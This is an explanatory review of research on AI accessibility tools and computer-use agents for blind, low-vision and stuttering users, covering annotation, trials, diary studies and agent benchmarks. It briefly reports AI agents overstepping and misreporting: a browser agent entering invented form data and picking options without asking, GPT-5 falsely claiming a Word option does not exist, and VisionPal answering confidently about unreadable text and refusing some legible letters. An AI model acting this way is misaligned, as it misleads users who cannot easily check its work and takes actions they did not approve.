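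Blind people's survey answers helped Garg and colleagues decide what a correct caption should contain, but four researchers judged what each photo showed. They recorded the product, brand and variety in 1,859 VizWiz photos, then checked models' captions against all three. GPT-4.1, the best of the four models tested, was right on 98.5% of the clear photos and 74.9% of those with flaws such as blur or bad framing.

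### Guidelines written with people who stutter

Tang and colleagues involved disabled people more directly, in annotating recordings of stuttered speech. One of the three researchers, Wu, stutters. They began with Sep-28k, a set of more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts about stuttering. Its annotators weren't clinicians and had learned from written descriptions and examples. Their agreement scores were only 0.11 for prolongations, which are stretched sounds, and 0.25 for blocks, in which the speaker gets stuck before or within a word.

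Wu and another researcher who stutters, Sridhar, had earlier re-annotated 2,621 of these clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter. Across five kinds of stuttering, they removed 939 labels and added 352. Prolongation labels changed most, with 288 removed and 35 added. Many of the removed labels were on ordinary speech, such as a long "um" from someone thinking about an answer.

Sridhar and Wu had favoured clips on which the original annotators agreed unanimously. Their corrections therefore suggest that annotators who don't stutter can agree and still be wrong. But there is no independent standard for deciding who is right, and the corrections rest on the judgement of two people.

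To write new guidelines, Tang and colleagues worked with eight people, seven of whom stutter. They included AI professionals, speech therapists and people who had contributed recordings. The group kept Sep-28k's five categories but changed how annotators should apply them:

- The definition of a prolongation changed from a stretched sound to a stretched syllable.
- Annotators should listen for breathing before and after a sentence, which may reveal a small block.
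- They should check the sound wave outside the segments marked by software, because the software can cut off quiet blocks.
- One word can contain several kinds of stuttering, and annotators can mark them all.

Labeling stuttered speech takes a lot of interpretation. In one recording, a speaker seemed to repeat the word "how" and stretch its first sound. Sridhar, who took part in the sessions, heard a single block and compared it to bumping repeatedly against a jammed door. Another speaker, Tatianna, agreed that her recording sounded like repetition but explained, "that's how I sound like when I have a block".

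People who stutter also disagreed with each other. Wu couldn't hear a light block that Sridhar had marked, and a therapist who stutters warned against relying too much on breathing. The group therefore proposed replacing majority votes with a chain of reviewers, each checking the previous one's work. The speakers who reviewed annotations of their own speech were generally satisfied, but Tang and colleagues did not test whether the guidelines improve agreement or speech recognition.

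This approach can't transfer directly to icons, because a blind annotator can't inspect a picture of a truck the way a person who stutters can listen to a recording. The pairs in Venugopalan and colleagues' project offer a better model. The sighted writer drafted each description, and the blind partner then listened to it to check that it made sense without the picture. For an icon, a sighted annotator could press the button and write a label. A blind partner could then listen to it alongside the neighbouring labels and predict what the button does. If the prediction was wrong, they would rewrite the label.

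### Cost, scale and the burden on contributors

The most common objection to involving disabled people is that there are too few of them to recruit. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) reports enrolling only 16 blind and low-vision raters, fewer than the number of sighted raters, because recruitment was slow and the usual crowdwork platforms were inaccessible to blind workers. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) also lists fatigue and dependence on advocacy organizations as difficulties.

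The objection is much stronger for annotating a whole collection than for rating a sample. Caption's raters rated roughly 200 buttons an hour. At that speed, two ratings for each of Apple's 327,879 icons would take about 3,300 hours, but two ratings for each of the 2,064 icons in the usefulness study would take about 21. Blind raters working by ear would need longer, but even if they took ten times as long, the usefulness study would need only about 210 hours. Apple paid for more than 7,000 hours of work to collect and annotate the screens.

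A cheaper option is to ask blind people what they need, turn their answers into guidelines and have sighted annotators apply them. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) describes such a project, in which 24 sighted annotators also removed requests they considered unnatural or impossible to act on. Pairs of annotators agreed only 62% of the time. Guidelines can describe what blind people generally prefer, but sighted annotators still have to guess how that applies to each case.

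The work may also burden disabled contributors in ways that a project's budget doesn't show. The four blind and low-vision students who rated lecture descriptions for *AD4EDU* (2026) were unpaid volunteers. Annotators of stuttered speech may have to replay a clip many times to count fast repetitions, and people who stutter can find it distressing to hear their own recordings. Tang and colleagues' participants decided not to mark ordinary hesitations, partly to limit the work.

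The people who can take on such work may not be typical either. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their small group probably leaned towards people with more money and technical skill. They also warn that disabled people may lower their expectations after years of inaccessible technology. A blind rater used to hearing "unlabeled" might call the label "truck" very useful without realizing that the button opens the map.

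## Trials and diaries with people who use screen readers

Several research teams have asked disabled people to try tools that describe real screens or the user's surroundings, because ratings of single labels can't show whether those labels let someone use an app. Most participants found the tools useful but often missed the tools' mistakes.

### Apple's trial of Screen Recognition

Zhang and colleagues gave Screen Recognition to nine people with visual impairments who had used VoiceOver for six to eleven years, and asked each to pick three iPhone apps that they found difficult or impossible to use. The participants spent ten minutes in each app with ordinary VoiceOver, then tried it with Screen Recognition, and rated its usability both ways from 1 (not usable at all) to 5 (completely usable).

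The average rating across 22 apps was 2.08 with ordinary VoiceOver and 3.73 with Screen Recognition. Participants discovered controls they hadn't known about in the apps they had found unusable. The participant with the new high score said the game was the first mainstream iPhone game they had been able to play, apart from Trivia Crack.

Two participants heard Screen Recognition labels that needed interpreting, such as "down arrow", and had to experiment to find out what the controls did. In a book-reading app, the tool made the text readable, but the user couldn't turn the page because that required a swipe from the edge of the screen. Screen Recognition works from pixels, so it can't detect a control that isn't visible.

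One participant's rating fell from 5 to 4 for a social media app that already worked well. The app's developers had set VoiceOver to read only the essentials of each post, while Screen Recognition added likes, retweets and hashtags. The extra details made browsing much slower, though the participant liked being able to switch on Screen Recognition to hear what ordinary VoiceOver left out.

The trial's design probably favoured the tool. Four of the nine participants were accessibility testers at Apple, though the team excluded testers who had advised on the design. All nine knew which version they were using and who had made it, and all used ordinary VoiceOver first. Zhang and colleagues kept this order because the participants were experienced and had already tried most of the apps. That experience largely removes the concern that practice with the apps favoured the tool, but people who have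 just struggled with an app for ten minutes may judge the next version generously.

The reported p-value, below 0.00004, makes the result look more certain than it is. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. If each of the nine people contributed one pair of average ratings, the lowest p-value this test could give is about 0.004. The team must therefore have treated each app as a separate observation, although ratings by the same person tend to be alike.

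These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the improvement than on its existence. If an app exposes nothing to VoiceOver, almost any working control is an improvement, so a high score doesn't depend on participants being polite. But the gain of 1.65 points applies mainly to apps that people chose because they were bad. The trial also didn't measure how often participants believed a wrong label.

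### Hearing a screen in groups

In a shopping app, TalkBack may stop separately at a product's picture, name, price and button. Hu and colleagues built SeeR, an Android screen reader that groups such elements into one stop. A language model summarizes each group, for example as the product's name and price, and the user can double-tap to hear the parts.

SeeR cut uninformative stops by 82.1%, from 28.8% of stops with TalkBack to 5.1%. Annotators, not blind users, produced this figure by judging the announcements on 50 screens. In a separate trial, the ten screen reader users the team had interviewed tried four tasks in two Chinese shopping and services apps: choosing the nearest cinema, finding the toppings for a drink, choosing the cheapest product, and opening the page for after-sales orders.

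| Measure | TalkBack | SeeR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the user trial | 34 of 37 | 36 of 37 |
| Average stops per task | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| Average time per task | 58.2 seconds | 38.3 seconds |
| Visible actions missing, all 50 screens | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| Visible actions missing, finance apps | 13.6% | 17.6% |

Practice does not appear to explain the time saved with SeeR. The half of the participants who used SeeR first saved about 28 seconds per task, while those who used it second, after more practice, saved about 12. But only one of the ten participants named TalkBack as a usual screen reader, and the interviewers had built SeeR. The difference of two completed tasks is also too small to show that SeeR helps people finish more tasks.

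Grouping controls can hide the one someone is looking for. In the after-sales task, TalkBack read out "after-sales" as participants moved through the controls, while SeeR first offered a broader section about orders. One participant completed this task with TalkBack but not with SeeR. Another said it was hard on first use to know whether a summary had left out something important.

The missing actions are the more serious problem, because a user who gets through a banking page in half the usual number of stops may reasonably think they have heard everything on it. SeeR left out 196 of the 1,324 actions that annotators could see on the screens, while TalkBack left out 161. Many of SeeR's omissions occurred because it worked from a record of the screen that lacked some actions in the accessibility tree.

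### Insight and its sighted participants

*Insight* (Owusu Ansah, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes an Android tool that sends the accessibility tree to Gemini 2.0 Flash, speaks a summary of the screen, and carries out spoken requests. Eleven people used both Insight and TalkBack to turn up a phone's volume and check what was in an Amazon shopping cart. They were 26–29% faster with Insight. About nine in ten found Insight easy to use, compared with about one in ten for TalkBack, and all eleven said they would use Insight daily.

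None of the eleven participants was blind. They were students in their twenties who got extra credit for a course and agreed to look away from the phone. They were probably beginners with TalkBack, since the slowest took nearly 500 seconds to check the cart. The paper lists this among its limitations, yet it concludes that Insight makes phones significantly more usable for blind people.

The trial does support the narrower claim that sighted beginners find talking to a phone easier than learning TalkBack's gestures. The same might be true of someone who has recently lost their sight. But the trial is weak evidence about experienced users like those in Apple's trial, who had used a screen reader for almost nine years on average. Insight's participants also complained that they couldn't interrupt its summaries, which would probably annoy blind users too. The summary of Amazon's home page is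 well over 100 words long.

### Two weeks of questions to GPT-4o

Diaries can show how people use a tool in daily life, which short trials can't. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 13 blind and seven low-vision people to keep a diary for two weeks in late 2024. The participants used VisionPal, an app in which GPT-4o described a photo in one sentence and answered questions about it. Most of the photos were of objects and surroundings, but eight participants also used VisionPal on their computer screens when their screen readers failed.

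The researchers compared VisionPal's output with the photos. About 92% of the one-sentence descriptions contained no errors, but the answers to questions were much less reliable:

| Result | All answerable questions | Questions about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with nothing false | 346 | 64 |
| Answered with something false | 122 | 54 |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 28 |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 | 10 |
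| Total | 549 | 156 |

The paper reports that VisionPal gave false information in 22.2% of cases overall and 34.6% of those about text and graphics. Excluding questions it didn't answer, the figures rise to 26% and 46%. The mistakes were often small and plausible, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. VisionPal sometimes refused to read private letters that were legible, and it tended to answer confidently when text was unreadable.

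Participants rated their trust in VisionPal at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of the 446 completed entries, typically after acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould. VisionPal's answer was no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Another participant got the wrong seat number for a flight and had trouble boarding.

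Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did not count how many false answers people noticed. Each trust rating covered a whole entry, and many entries contained no errors, so the high ratings don't prove that people missed most of the false answers. But one participant gradually stopped checking answers after VisionPal was repeatedly right. The researchers had told all participants not to make critical decisions based on the app alone, so people may check even less without that warning.

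The study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the models of late 2026 would almost certainly make fewer of these mistakes.

### How many errors people catch

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) directly tested error detection. Twelve blind people photographed 15 groceries at home, twice each, with an app that named the item, and then said whether the name was right. The app was right 76% of the time, and on average participants caught 49% of its errors. They did no better in the second round.

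When participants accepted a wrong name, they were certain or very certain 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they accepted a right one. They could tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes because the broth moved more like a liquid, but a can of Coke feels the same as a can of Diet Coke. Eight of the twelve participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

Participants coped better when the app indicated that it didn't recognize an object. It responded "Don't know" 216 times, and the study's rules then required another photo. In all but ten cases, participants changed something before taking it, usually by turning the object to show another side.

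The same difference matters on a screen, where "Button unlabeled" is a cue to be careful. A tool that replaces every "unlabeled" with a guess makes many buttons usable, but when it guesses wrong, users hear a fluent name and lose that cue.

People with some sight can catch an app's errors by comparing its output with what they see. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) describes an app that highlights objects in a phone's camera view for people with low vision, and all the participants noticed recognition errors this way. Studies that combine blind and low-vision participants may therefore make errors look easier to catch than they are for people who see nothing.

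Better models will make fewer errors, but people may also check them less. *NaviNote* (2026), a study of a navigation tool for blind and low-vision people, reports only one case in 605 in which the system invented an answer and the participant accepted it. That participant was misled about whom a statue depicted. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half of the errors, so that 5% of its answers mislead the user. If a better version is wrong 5% of the time but the user has stopped checking, 5% of its answers still mislead the user.

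### How people check and argue back

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people, all but one of them blind, for *Misfitting With AI* (2024). Participants did many of their checks of AI output using other senses or what they already knew. One shook cans to tell beans from corn. Another asked Be My AI, a GPT-4 app that describes photos, for the extension number of an office phone, then dialled it to see if the phone would ring, and reached the school counsellor. Familiar errors in text, such as "dot corn" for "dot com", were easy to correct.

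People wanted a second opinion when more was at stake. Blind users in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to check medicine labels with a sighted person or with several AI tools, and one participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would not fully trust AI with medicine. But people in the second study often blamed everyday errors on their own camera work instead of the model. Screen tools largely avoid this confusion because they take a sharp screenshot, so nobody has to aim a camera.

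Many of the other checks, such as shaking an object, don't work on a screen. Users can press a button to find out what it does, as Apple's participants did with the down arrow, but this is a poor way to test a button that spends money. A sighted helper can read the screen, but will also see private details such as a card number or prescription.

Checking by ear also takes longer. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people asked AI tools for help with computer problems, and some of the instructions referred to buttons that didn't exist. A sighted person can usually see that a button isn't there, but these users had to go through the whole interface with a screen reader to be sure. A participant in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, called detecting such errors "really taxing".

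Users who suspect an error can't always get it corrected. Be My AI described one person's white cane as a hiking pole, then repeated the mistake when the person asked which of the two it was. The participant with the wrong extension number told Be My AI about the error and received an apology. The participant believed that such feedback improved the system, but an apology isn't evidence that the model will do better.

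### Comparing several descriptions

Some users already compare tools. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested whether software could make this easier. Fifteen blind screen reader users looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. For three images, they had a single description. For another three, they had a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the rest, the software merged the nine descriptions and summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

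Participants flagged 0.53 claims per image with one description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. In 45 readings of each kind, they correctly identified 7 false claims with one description and 63 with the summary. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 to 3.93.

When people had only one description, they relied heavily on its style. They thought more than half of the claims they flagged lacked detail. One participant trusted a chart description because it avoided words like "perhaps" and sounded "more factual", although it contained some of the worst errors in the study.

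The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. Nine descriptions usually contain more false claims than one, so participants had more to find, and the study didn't measure what share of the false claims they caught. False alarms also rose, from five to 13. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had included it. Comparing descriptions can't reveal an error that all the models make.

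Hearing three labels for every icon on a toolbar would be tiresome, so a screen reader could compare the models' labels in the background and warn the user only when the labels for a button conflict. This would be more informative than VoiceOver's "Possibly", which comes before good and bad guesses alike. Garg and colleagues note that most platforms offer blind users little help of this kind. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed asked for confidence ratings, but one objected that a model would only be rating its own output.

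### Three faults on payment and medicine screens

The following cases are illustrations, though studies have documented similar errors.

Suppose a pharmacy app shows a circular arrow beside a repeat prescription. The arrow orders another month's supply, but a model labels it "refresh". A customer who wants to check whether yesterday's order went through double-taps "refresh" and unknowingly orders the tablets again. They might have left the button alone if they had heard "unlabeled". The closest documented case is the wrong medicine dose in the diary study, where the model misread text rather than an icon. The paper doesn't report that anyone took the wrong amount.

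A wrong state can be harder to catch. Suppose a charity's payment page offers "One-time" and "Monthly", with "Monthly" selected, and the model reports that "One-time" is selected. The donor hears the expected amount, 20 dollars, and pays. The first payment is the same either way, so the donor may not discover the mistake until the second. Apple's 2021 software misidentified the selected segment in about a quarter of such controls, though newer models should do better. The charity could prevent the problem with a confirmation page that includes the sentence "You will pay 20 dollars every month", because screen readers handle plain text well.

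Alharbi and colleagues documented that when Microsoft's Seeing AI app read paper forms aloud, it read the words beside a checkbox without mentioning the box, and skipped the blank spaces for answers. Suppose a tool does the same with a prescription form on a screen. The user hears "I have started taking another medicine", takes it for part of the instructions, and submits the form with the box empty. The pharmacist then sees no reason to check whether the two medicines are safe together.

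In this last case, the user never hears a suspicious label, so they have no reason to question the description. Comparing models would help only if one of them mentioned the checkbox. The user could also turn off the describing tool and go through the form again with the ordinary screen reader, which will announce the checkbox if the developer exposed it.

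## Recordings of disabled people's computer use and tests of agents

Unlike a tool that only describes the screen, a computer-use agent also operates the software for the user. Agents learn partly from recordings of people using software. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) note in *A11y-CUA Dataset* that existing recordings overwhelmingly show sighted people, who point with a mouse or tap a screen.

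An agent that works the same way may suit a blind customer well enough until it makes a mistake. A sighted customer can then take over with the mouse, but someone using a screen reader first has to work out which page is open and where the focus is.

Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, describe a session in which a 31-year-old engineer with low vision used Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, by voice. Comet gave him only visual feedback while it worked. During one long wait, he knew it was still running only because he could make out a coloured animation around the page and knew that such systems can be slow. Someone who couldn't see the animation would have known even less. On a government form, Comet entered invented data without asking him. On a shopping site, it chose a product option without telling him there was a choice.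 He still liked the fluent conversation and was optimistic about such browsers. The session involved only one participant, an expert who normally enlarges the screen and doesn't use speech.

### Sixty tasks with a mouse or a screen reader

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people attempting the same 60 tasks on Windows, to compare how the two groups worked. The team drew on help articles and user forums for the tasks, and adapted 15 from OSWorld, a standard test for agents. The tasks included putting a ten-inch frying pan in a Walmart basket, setting the screen brightness to 50%, and copying speaking notes from Word into PowerPoint.

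The A11y-CUA dataset contains 40.4 hours of recordings and 158,325 events. Software recorded the screen, the computer's sound, every key press and click, and any change in accessibility settings. It also saved copies of the accessibility tree as participants moved between windows, so researchers can look up which element a participant was using. AndroidControl, by comparison, stores only the coordinates of each tap.

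Sighted participants completed about 99% of the tasks and took 92 seconds on average. Blind and low-vision participants completed about 85% and took 211 seconds. They never used the mouse, and 72% of their key presses were Tab or arrow keys, which mostly move from one item to the next. They worked at about the same pace (0.85 actions per second, against 0.79 for sighted participants), so nearly all the extra time came from extra actions.

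The comparison has a flaw, because all the blind and low-vision participants controlled the team's laptops over the internet, while five of the eight sighted participants used them in person. The team checked beforehand that delays did not meaningfully affect use. Even a delay of a tenth of a second on each of the 179 key presses in an average task would account for only 18 of the 119 extra seconds.

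The 85% success rate partly reflects the software and the rules of the study. All eight blind and low-vision participants failed to record a selected part of the screen, which every sighted participant did by dragging the mouse. The keyboard method needed complex shortcuts that they didn't know. The researchers also ended tasks after about eight minutes, so participants might have finished some of the other tasks with more time. Two participants' custom shortcuts didn't work on the researchers' laptops.

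### No single way to use a screen reader

The averages hide large differences among the blind and low-vision participants. Some mostly "walked" through a page with Tab and the arrow keys. Others jumped between larger chunks with Ctrl and Shift shortcuts, or used the Alt and Windows keys to go through menus. One participant, who mostly walked, needed 479 actions and almost twelve minutes to log in to Target's website and choose a default store. Another needed 298 actions and under five minutes. On one Word task, one participant used 448 actions and another used 39.

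Shortcuts didn't always work better. One participant who relied on Ctrl shortcuts failed to copy the text out of a screenshot, while another who navigated through the interface succeeded. The person who had used screen readers longest, for 25 years, completed the fewest tasks (72%). The fastest blind or low-vision participant averaged 133 seconds per task, faster than the slowest sighted participant, who averaged 151. With only eight people in each group, these comparisons can't show which method is best, but they show that an agent built to imitate the average screen reader user would suit few of them.

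Blind and low-vision participants also checked their work more. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking and often repeated an action to confirm its result. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest training agents by rewarding short, stable paths and penalizing repeated backtracking. Such penalties would need care because some of the repetition in these recordings is deliberate checking. An agent that learned to skip those checks might be faster but less safe.

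### Agents with only a keyboard or a magnified screen

The team then gave the same 60 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the time the best general model on OSWorld, and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. By default, the agent saw the whole screen and used both mouse and keyboard. In a second condition, it had only the keyboard, with NVDA running. In a third, it had both mouse and keyboard but saw only part of a screen enlarged to 150%.

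| Average per task | Sighted people | Blind and low-vision people | Claude, default | Claude, keyboard only | Claude, magnified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | 85% | 78.3% | 41.7% | 28.3% |
| Time | 92 s | 211 s | 325 s | 651 s | 1,072 s |
| Mouse actions | 52 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Tab and arrow keys | 6 | 130 | 23 | 78 | 84 |
| Characters typed | 15 | 36 | 45 | 126 | 150 |
| Shortcuts | 1 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

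Claude's percentages correspond to 47, 25 and 17 tasks out of 60. The drop from 47 to 25 is too large to be due to chance. The figure for the magnified screen is less certain, because one passage in the paper lists only two successes for that agent, which would be 3%.

Qwen completed 20% of the tasks in the default condition and none with only a keyboard or on a magnified screen. With only a keyboard, it repeatedly pressed Alt+Tab but never reached the right application. On the magnified screen, it gave coordinates for the full screen instead of the enlarged view, so its clicks landed in the wrong places. The 0% on the magnified screen is therefore due to mismatched coordinates and is little evidence of how the model would perform with low vision.

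Neither condition reproduced assistive technology closely. The team told the keyboard-only agent to take a screenshot before and after every action. The NVDA screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use its speech or the accessibility tree. The agent was therefore more like a sighted person without a mouse than a screen reader user. Seeing the screen helped it, but it lacked the names, roles and announcements that blind people rely on, so an agent with full access to a screen reader might do better or worse than 41.7%.

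The magnified condition had no human equivalent in the study. The team recruited one person who used a magnifier along with a screen reader, but left that person's data out of the analysis of how blind and low-vision people worked. Also, many people with low vision enlarge the screen by much more than 150%.

The keyboard-only agent produced about 1.2 times as many recorded events as the blind and low-vision participants, but it typed 3.5 times as many characters and used half as many shortcuts. This was because it often typed long commands where people explored folders and menus. People usually repaired a mistake by redoing the last step, while the agent often started again. When a dialog opened, the agent often kept sending commands to the wrong window. It also tended to stop before the final "Save" or "Submit".

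For a blind user who just wants a task done, the default agent is the fairer comparison, because an agent doesn't have to give up the mouse. It still took longer and succeeded less often than the blind and low-vision participants did by themselves. The agent did no better even on tasks that carried work between applications, where the participants' success rate was lowest (66%). The paper gives the agent's success rate on those tasks as 58% in one place and 33% in another. The keyboard results matter more for an agent that has to teach a screen reader user, hand over a half-finished task, or test whether a program works without a mouse.

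### Three weeks of commands from blind users

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind screen reader users aged 24 to 68 an agent called OLLA to use on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They did this because a fixed list of tasks can't show what blind people would ask an agent to do. They encouraged the participants to give OLLA at least ten commands a day. For each step, OLLA sent a screenshot and the accessibility tree to GPT-5, carried out the action GPT-5 chose, and gave audio feedback.

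The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, most often Word and Excel. Four annotators first did each task themselves to find the steps it needed, then judged what the agent had done. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.84. GPT-5 completed 661 commands (52.5%), partly completed 431 and failed at 166.

On the commands it partly completed, it finished an average of 68% of the steps. This may be no better than outright failure, because the user may be left with a partly changed document and have to work out which changes were made.

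The annotators could assign several causes to one command. The table shows the most common causes for GPT-5, with examples from the study's recordings.

| What went wrong | GPT-5 commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used a control that didn't match the screen | 147 | Looked for "Protect Document" under the wrong tab |
| Missed an option behind a menu or dialog | 128 | Stopped at the largest table in the visible grid when the user wanted 15 by 15 |
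| Followed a familiar procedure that didn't fit | 102 | Went to the "Review" tab to add a comment when the button was under "Home" |
| Dropped part of the request | 89 | Changed the font but not its size |
| Stopped too early or too late | 76 | Kept adding new sheets to a workbook |
| Chose a common option instead of the requested one | 68 | Set normal margins when the user wanted custom ones |
| Lost track of what had come before | 61 | Couldn't return to the previous sheet |

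Some of these mistakes are obvious on the screen but easy to miss by ear. A sighted person would notice three extra sheets at the bottom of a workbook, while a blind user might discover them only after sending the file to a colleague.

The agent could also be wrong about what a program can do. One participant asked for custom margins in Word, and the agent reported that no such option existed, although Word has one. A blind user who doesn't search the menus might reasonably conclude that Word can't do it. Kodandaram and colleagues don't count these false reports separately, so it is unclear how common they were.

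The 52.5% success rate covers only tasks that participants were willing to try. Some avoided tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. Some also gave up on kinds of task that had failed before. For example, trouble with formatting in Word put them off similar tasks in OneNote. Skipping tasks that were likely to fail probably raised the success rate, but avoiding sensitive tasks could have raised or lowered it. The study also left out web applications, where people do much of their shopping and banking.

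The team later ran the same commands on four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use completed 43.9%. Two open models did worse, with UI-TARS at 39.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B at 37.9%. GPT-5's lead over Claude could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The conditions also differed, because GPT-5 had worked on participants' own computers, while the others started each command in a freshly opened application.

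That difference may help explain why GPT-5, surprisingly, followed a familiar but unsuitable procedure on 102 commands, while the other models averaged 58. GPT-5 may have learned Microsoft's instructions better and relied on them too much, or the menus on participants' own computers may have been arranged differently.

In interviews, participants often wanted the agent to explain an unfamiliar window, find a hidden control, or teach them the steps so they could do the task themselves next time, rather than fully automate it. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

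### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and neither study tested late-2026 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which would almost certainly complete more of the tasks. But completing more tasks would not by itself make an agent easier to follow by ear or make it ask before spending money.

*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents NeXUI, a benchmark in which an agent has to explain each step in language suited to someone who can't see the screen. In 43 of the 225 tasks, the agent must also stop for approval. When asked to prepare a payment, for example, it passes if it fills in the details and stops before the final button, and fails if it pays without asking. A test that checked only whether the payment went through would wrongly pass an agent that paid without asking.

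Patapati tested three Gemini models on 25 of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 10. These scores probably understate what agents can do. The models received no screenshots, and Flash models are not Google's most capable. The benchmark also accepts only one route through each task, so an agent that takes another sensible route fails. Gemini 3.5 Flash's explanations scored 0.74 on average, but Patapati reports no ratings by blind people, who would be the best judges of whether an explanation helps.

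### Models that play disabled users

Some researchers also want to use models to simulate disabled users, so that designers can test products quickly and cheaply. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest that their recordings could help build these simulations for early tests, but not to replace disabled participants. A simulated user is useful only if it has trouble where a real one would, and researchers check this in several ways.

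One way to test an agent that checks accessibility is to compare the faults it reports with a list that people have reviewed, as in *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026). This can reveal missed faults and false alarms, but the list may be incomplete. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites evidence that judgements based on accessibility guidelines don't always match the problems disabled people encounter.

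*InterA11y* (2026) cites research that found general web agents unreliable at evaluating accessibility, even though they could complete web tasks. One reason, according to *ScreenAudit* (2025), is that a model can only guess how an interface will respond to a screen reader unless it runs one. ScreenAudit's software therefore operates a real screen reader and passes the output to the model. But InterA11y notes that TaskAudit, another agent that operates a screen reader, still reports faults that aren't there.

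*Not There Yet* (Natalie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct check by comparing GPT-4o's answers with those of 40 people with low vision. Each person answered multiple-choice questions about up to 25 images, such as what colour someone's hair was, and GPT-4o was then told to answer as that person would. Its answers matched the participants' 59% of the time when the prompt said only that the person had a visual impairment, and adding details of the person's eyesight made no difference.

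A model that ignored the participants' eyesight and always gave the right answer would have done about as well as that 59%, because the participants answered about 60% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o came close to always giving the right answer, with 92% correct under the minimal prompt. When told that it was blind, it answered every question with "I can't tell". Agreement rose to 70% when the prompt included both details of the person's eyesight and an example of their answers, but a designer would have to recruit the person to get that example.

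Models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash with personas, which are short descriptions of a person for the model to imitate. In one test, the models played 56 real people with low vision and read sentences in smaller and smaller print. Each persona gave the person's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and eye chart score.

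None of the models predicted people's reading limits better than a simple rule that copied the eye-chart score. The rule was off by about one and a half lines of the chart on average. It fails for many people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, because they may recognize single letters but be unable to read a sentence of the same size. The models made the same mistake, even though the persona included the disease. The same three facts were enough for a basic statistical formula to better identify people who read worse than their chart score suggested.

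Chen also compared describing poor eyesight to models with showing them its effects. Fourteen models named objects in photos while playing someone with 20/940 vision. Sighted people who saw photos blurred to match could only guess, but the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. When the models received the blurred photos, their accuracy fell, and in seven it fell as much as people's did. The three leading models could estimate fairly well how much blur would affect people, but their answers when playing the role didn't reflect this.

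A simulated user can also match one group by accident. In data on subtitles, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two lines of text to three, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. The models chose two lines with every persona and also without one. A designer who tested only the deaf personas would have thought the simulation was accurate. Chen's personas were short, so richer descriptions might work better, and some of the groups were small.

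Models may also repeat stereotypes. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models answered questionnaires as disabled people and tended to report less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Some of these gaps exist in real populations, so a low income in one profile isn't an error. But a company that relied on such profiles might conclude, without asking any disabled customers, that they wouldn't buy an expensive product.

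Simulating a screen reader user should be easier in one respect than simulating someone with low vision, because software can withhold the screenshot and give the model only what the screen reader speaks. A model that receives only "Button unlabeled" can't see the truck icon on the button. But it can read a whole page of text at once and doesn't get tired or lose its place, so it might pass a checkout page that takes a blind customer ten minutes to complete.

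## Experiments on whether more data from disabled people makes models fairer

Many people who collect recordings and photos from disabled people hope to make models fairer. They assume that models work badly for disabled people because the training data include too few of them, and that adding more data from them would fix this. Experiments with other groups cast doubt on this, but research on blind people's photos suggests that some kinds of missing data do matter.

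### Measuring a gap between groups

One common measure of fairness is equal opportunity. It looks only at people who should get a good outcome and compares how often the model gives it to them in each group. This share is the true-positive rate, and the gap between an advantaged group $a$ and a disadvantaged group $d$ is:

$$EO = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, a) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, d)$$

Here $y=1$ means that the person should get the good outcome, and $\hat{y}=1$ means that the model gives it.

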